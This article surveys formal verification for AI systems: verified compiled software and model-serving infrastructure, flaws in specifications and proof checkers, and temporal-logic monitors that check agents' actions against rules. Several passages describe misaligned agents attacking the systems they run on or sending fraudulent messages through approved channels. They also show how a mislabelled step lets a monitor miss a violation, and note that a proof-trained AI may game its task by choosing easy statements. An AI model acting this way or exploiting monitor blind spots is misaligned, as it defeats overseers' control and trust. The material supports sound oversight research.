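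The guarantees hold in a simplified model of a computer, where each program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on a RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. Most servers use other processors, mainly x86. The proofs do not cover x86 versions of the programs, because the same source code compiles to different instructions. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) described a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. Leip acknowledges that x86 is harder to model than RISC-V. Both projects verify compiled code, so a compiler bug cannot invalidate their results.

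Claude found proofs for the 239 entry points but not for some others. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited outsiders to check the work.

The author list is unusually strong evidence of contact between the fields. It includes Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who had worked on compact proofs about small transformers, and Nicholas Carlini, who had broken many defences against adversarial examples. Here they used a neural network to prove properties of ordinary software.

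### From the network to the software around it

Other researchers have similarly turned to verifying ordinary software, because it avoids the two main obstacles to verifying a language model. Such software is far smaller than a model with a trillion parameters, and engineers can often define what it must not do.

*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, a project that ARIA funds through its 2026 cybersecurity call. Researchers at Imperial College London, EPFL in Switzerland and elsewhere are building software for serving language models, with machine-checked proofs that it works correctly. Such software runs many customers' requests through a model and returns the answers. Several customers' requests may share one graphics processor, so a bug could expose one customer's data to another or shut down the service for everyone. Proving that one customer's request reveals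 nothing about another's is difficult, but it does not require defining a good answer.

The case for this work goes beyond ordinary security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda published in July, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It argues for verification partly because AI agents may attack weaknesses in the systems they run on, and because people may not be able to monitor everything the agents do. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes research into whether formal methods could "meaningfully secure the infrastructure" that AI runs on.

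Suppose a company runs an agent in an isolated environment and proves that data can leave only through an approved channel. As with a shield, the guarantee does not depend on the agent's goals or abilities. But it does not cover what the data contains, so an agent with permission to send emails could still send a fraudulent one. Verified infrastructure can therefore make a misaligned agent easier to contain without making it aligned.

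### Why the specification becomes the bottleneck

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus of the formal methods company Runtime Verification discuss a test by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code. Cherny had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but it does not establish that the toolkit is correct, because AI had also written the formal model and the specification.

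A Lean check has the same limit. It establishes that a proof supports a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy

aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n ≥ 3.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean will accept it as well-formed, but nobody can prove it, so the mistake is fairly harmless. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous, because the proof will succeed and a reader may take it for a proof of the intended theorem.

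Comparing the two statements can take a lot of work. When OpenAI released a large collection of mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code, but in about 38 of these the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not said that it did. In another case, the formal statement of one theorem depended on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and a mistake in any of them could change the statement's meaning.

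The proof checker can also be wrong. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* used a bug in Lean to make a bogus proof appear checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Such a bug is serious, but Lean's developers could fix it once for everybody, whereas every new program needs its own specification.

Specifications also tend to leave out parts of a program that nobody thought important. Lean-zip is a compression program with proofs about how it compresses and decompresses data. A 156-byte file whose header lists a content size of several exabytes can crash it, because the program tries to reserve that much memory. The proofs are correct, but they do not cover the code that reads the header.

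Anthropic and Theorem could work on 123 libraries at once because programmers had already written the fuzz tests. The zlib proof also used an existing standard. Most software has nothing comparable, as the title of Mike Dodds' June 2025 essay for Galois, *Specifications Don't Exist*, suggests. AI can draft a specification, but no proof checker can determine whether the draft describes what people want. Rushby found the same gap in expert systems in 1988, and Russell and colleagues gave this gap as their reason in 2015 for treating validity separately from verification.

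This limits how much easily produced proofs can help alignment. They weaken the old objection that formal methods take too much work, but not the objection that nobody can define good behaviour for a chatbot. An AI system trained to produce finished proofs may also learn to choose statements that are easy to prove, so people have to check its specifications more carefully than its proofs.

### Tracking a rule with temporal logic

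A company may be able to specify a few rules for an AI agent even if it cannot specify good behaviour in general. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents a method for checking whether an agent obeys such rules. The method uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, so a company can also use it when its product relies on somebody else's model. Klassen and McIlraith had earlier brought side effects back into classical planning.

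It uses a labeller, which can be a language model, to read each step and decide which relevant events have occurred. A monitor then checks those events against a rule written in linear temporal logic (LTL). The monitor uses LTL progression, which rewrites the rule after each step into whatever the remaining steps must satisfy.

One of their examples is "Do not ship the product until after payment is confirmed". Let s mean that the agent ships the product and p that payment is confirmed. The rule can then be written as

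¬s W p,

where W, or "weak until", means that s must stay false until p becomes true. If p never becomes true, s must stay false forever. (The ordinary "until" would also require the customer to pay eventually, which is not up to the agent.) The formula is equivalent to

p ∨ (¬s ∧ next(¬s W p)).

This form shows how to rewrite the rule. If payment is confirmed at the current step, the whole formula becomes true. If the agent ships without a confirmed payment, it becomes false. If neither happens, the original rule carries over to the next step:

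| Step | Event | Label | What remains of the rule | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A customer orders a lamp | None | ¬s W p | Undecided |
| 2 | The agent asks for payment | None | ¬s W p | Undecided |
| 3 | The agent ships the lamp | s | False | Violated |
| 4 | The bank confirms payment | p | False | Violated |

If the last two events happened in the opposite order, the rule would become true at step 3 and the agent could ship at step 4. The monitor does not need to reread the history, so it handles a payment that arrives after two months as easily as one that arrives after two minutes. It also records the steps that changed the formula, so an auditor can see how the agent broke the rule.

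Even this small rule would let the agent ship a second lamp without payment, because the formula stays true once the customer has paid for the first. A person would understand that the rule applies to every order, but the formula needs a separate copy for each one.

Alamdari and colleagues clearly borrowed LTL progression from planning research in symbolic AI. They cite work from 2000 by Fahiem Bacchus and Froduald Kabanza, who used temporal logic to guide a planner's search. Alamdari and colleagues presented their result at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and their paper also cites alignment work on constitutional AI and on monitoring models' reasoning.

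### Where labelling errors enter

Alamdari and colleagues prove that the monitor is sound, meaning that once it reports a rule as violated or satisfied, nothing that happens later can reverse that verdict. But the theorem assumes that the labeller never reports an event that did not happen and never misses one that matters.

Suppose that at step 2 the customer writes "I've just paid" and the labeller marks this as a confirmed payment. The rule becomes true, so the monitor reports no violation when the agent ships a lamp that hasn't been paid for. If the labeller instead reads "We'll ship it as soon as you pay" as a shipment, the monitor reports a permanent violation. To deal with such false alarms, Alamdari and colleagues added a version that resets the rule after each violation and continues monitoring.

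Labelling errors build up over many steps, as errors in a world model do, although many would not affect the verdict. A company can avoid some labelling errors by taking labels from its own records, such as a payment database, which is better evidence of payment than anything in the conversation.

### Comparison with language-model judges

A simpler alternative is to give a language model the rules in English and ask it to find violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared this with their method in three simulated environments, where agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or carried out a science experiment. They averaged each method's F1 score over 40 runs. The score is high only if a method finds most of the real violations and raises few false alarms.

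The monitor that used a language model as its labeller scored highest. Even with a small labelling model, it matched or beat the largest models acting as judges, so a company could check its agents without paying for a frontier model. The judges still scored lower than the monitor when given examples of violations. Giving them correct labels for every step did not reliably help either, which suggests that they could recognise the events but had trouble reasoning about their order.

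The comparison somewhat favours the monitor. Alamdari and colleagues determined the right answers by running the same monitor with perfect labels, so only labelling errors could lower its score. They also translated the rules for two of the environments into logic by hand. If a formula did not quite match the English rule, a judge that read the rule correctly would have lost points.

A second experiment tested the judges' reasoning more directly. Each model read a list of random observations, such as a red oval beside a deer, and had to decide whether event A occurred and event B followed later. The gap between the two events ranged from 1 to 1,000 steps. Smaller models began to fail at a gap of about 10 steps and eventually did little better than guessing. Frontier models handled this simple pattern well but declined similarly on a more complicated one. On that pattern, their accuracy also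 fell as the number of rules rose from 1 to 20 and as each step contained more irrelevant details.

The models in this experiment could not use tools. A model that could write and run a short program might have avoided most of the errors, and Alamdari and colleagues suggest studying monitors that language models write as code. Such monitors would still rely on a program, rather than the model's own judgement, to track events.

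### Preventing violations

A monitor that reports an unpaid shipment after the lamp has left the warehouse is of limited use. Alamdari and colleagues therefore extended their method to predict violations. At each step, the program generates several possible continuations, three steps long in the experiments, and counts how many break a rule. If four out of ten continuations ship the lamp before payment, the estimated risk is 40%. When the risk exceeds a chosen threshold, the program intervenes in one of three ways:

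- It generates five possible outputs and picks the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It adds the remaining part of the rule to the prompt, in English, and tells the agent to check that it complies.
- It replaces the output with one from a copy of the model that has instructions to follow the rules but not to complete the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these interventions reduced the rate of violations without significantly harming task performance. The size of the reduction varied, and no intervention was clearly best for every agent. Alamdari and colleagues excluded models so capable that they rarely broke the rules, and those models would have less to gain from the interventions.

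Unlike a shield, prediction by sampling requires no model of the environment, but it offers no guarantee, because a rare violation may not appear in any of the samples. In the lamp example, a company could build a shipping tool that works only after the payment database shows a payment. The monitor is more useful for rules about the conversation itself. In one example from Alamdari and colleagues, an agent must greet the customer warmly and give its identification number before discussing anything else, and no database records whether a greeting was warm.

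### Checking answers and training data

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a related commercial service that became generally available in August 2025, compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. Software converts the policy into variables and logical rules, which the customer can inspect and correct. A language model then translates each question and answer into the same variables, and a solver determines whether the answer is consistent with the rules.

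For example, a policy might grant parental leave only to employees with at least 12 months of service. If a chatbot tells someone who has worked there for eight months that they qualify, the solver will find a contradiction and can identify the rule responsible. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%. The solver's reasoning is exact, so most of the remaining risk is in the translation. If the language model misses the eight months, the solver will check the wrong claim.

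Other researchers are applying similar checks to agents' actions. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) lists several recent examples, including AgentFlow, which uses an SMT solver to check policies about where an agent may send data. Another system uses answer set programming, a language from knowledge representation, to check a model's inputs and outputs against facts about a particular field.

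The paper's own method, SPL, applies logic earlier. It uses explicit rules to label which of two answers is better for training, and a solver checks whether the rules are consistent. For example, a rule that favours refusing questions about drug doses conflicts with one that favours answering questions from nurses when a nurse asks about a dose. Finding the conflict before training lets the developer decide which rule should take priority, instead of leaving the model to learn from contradictory labels.
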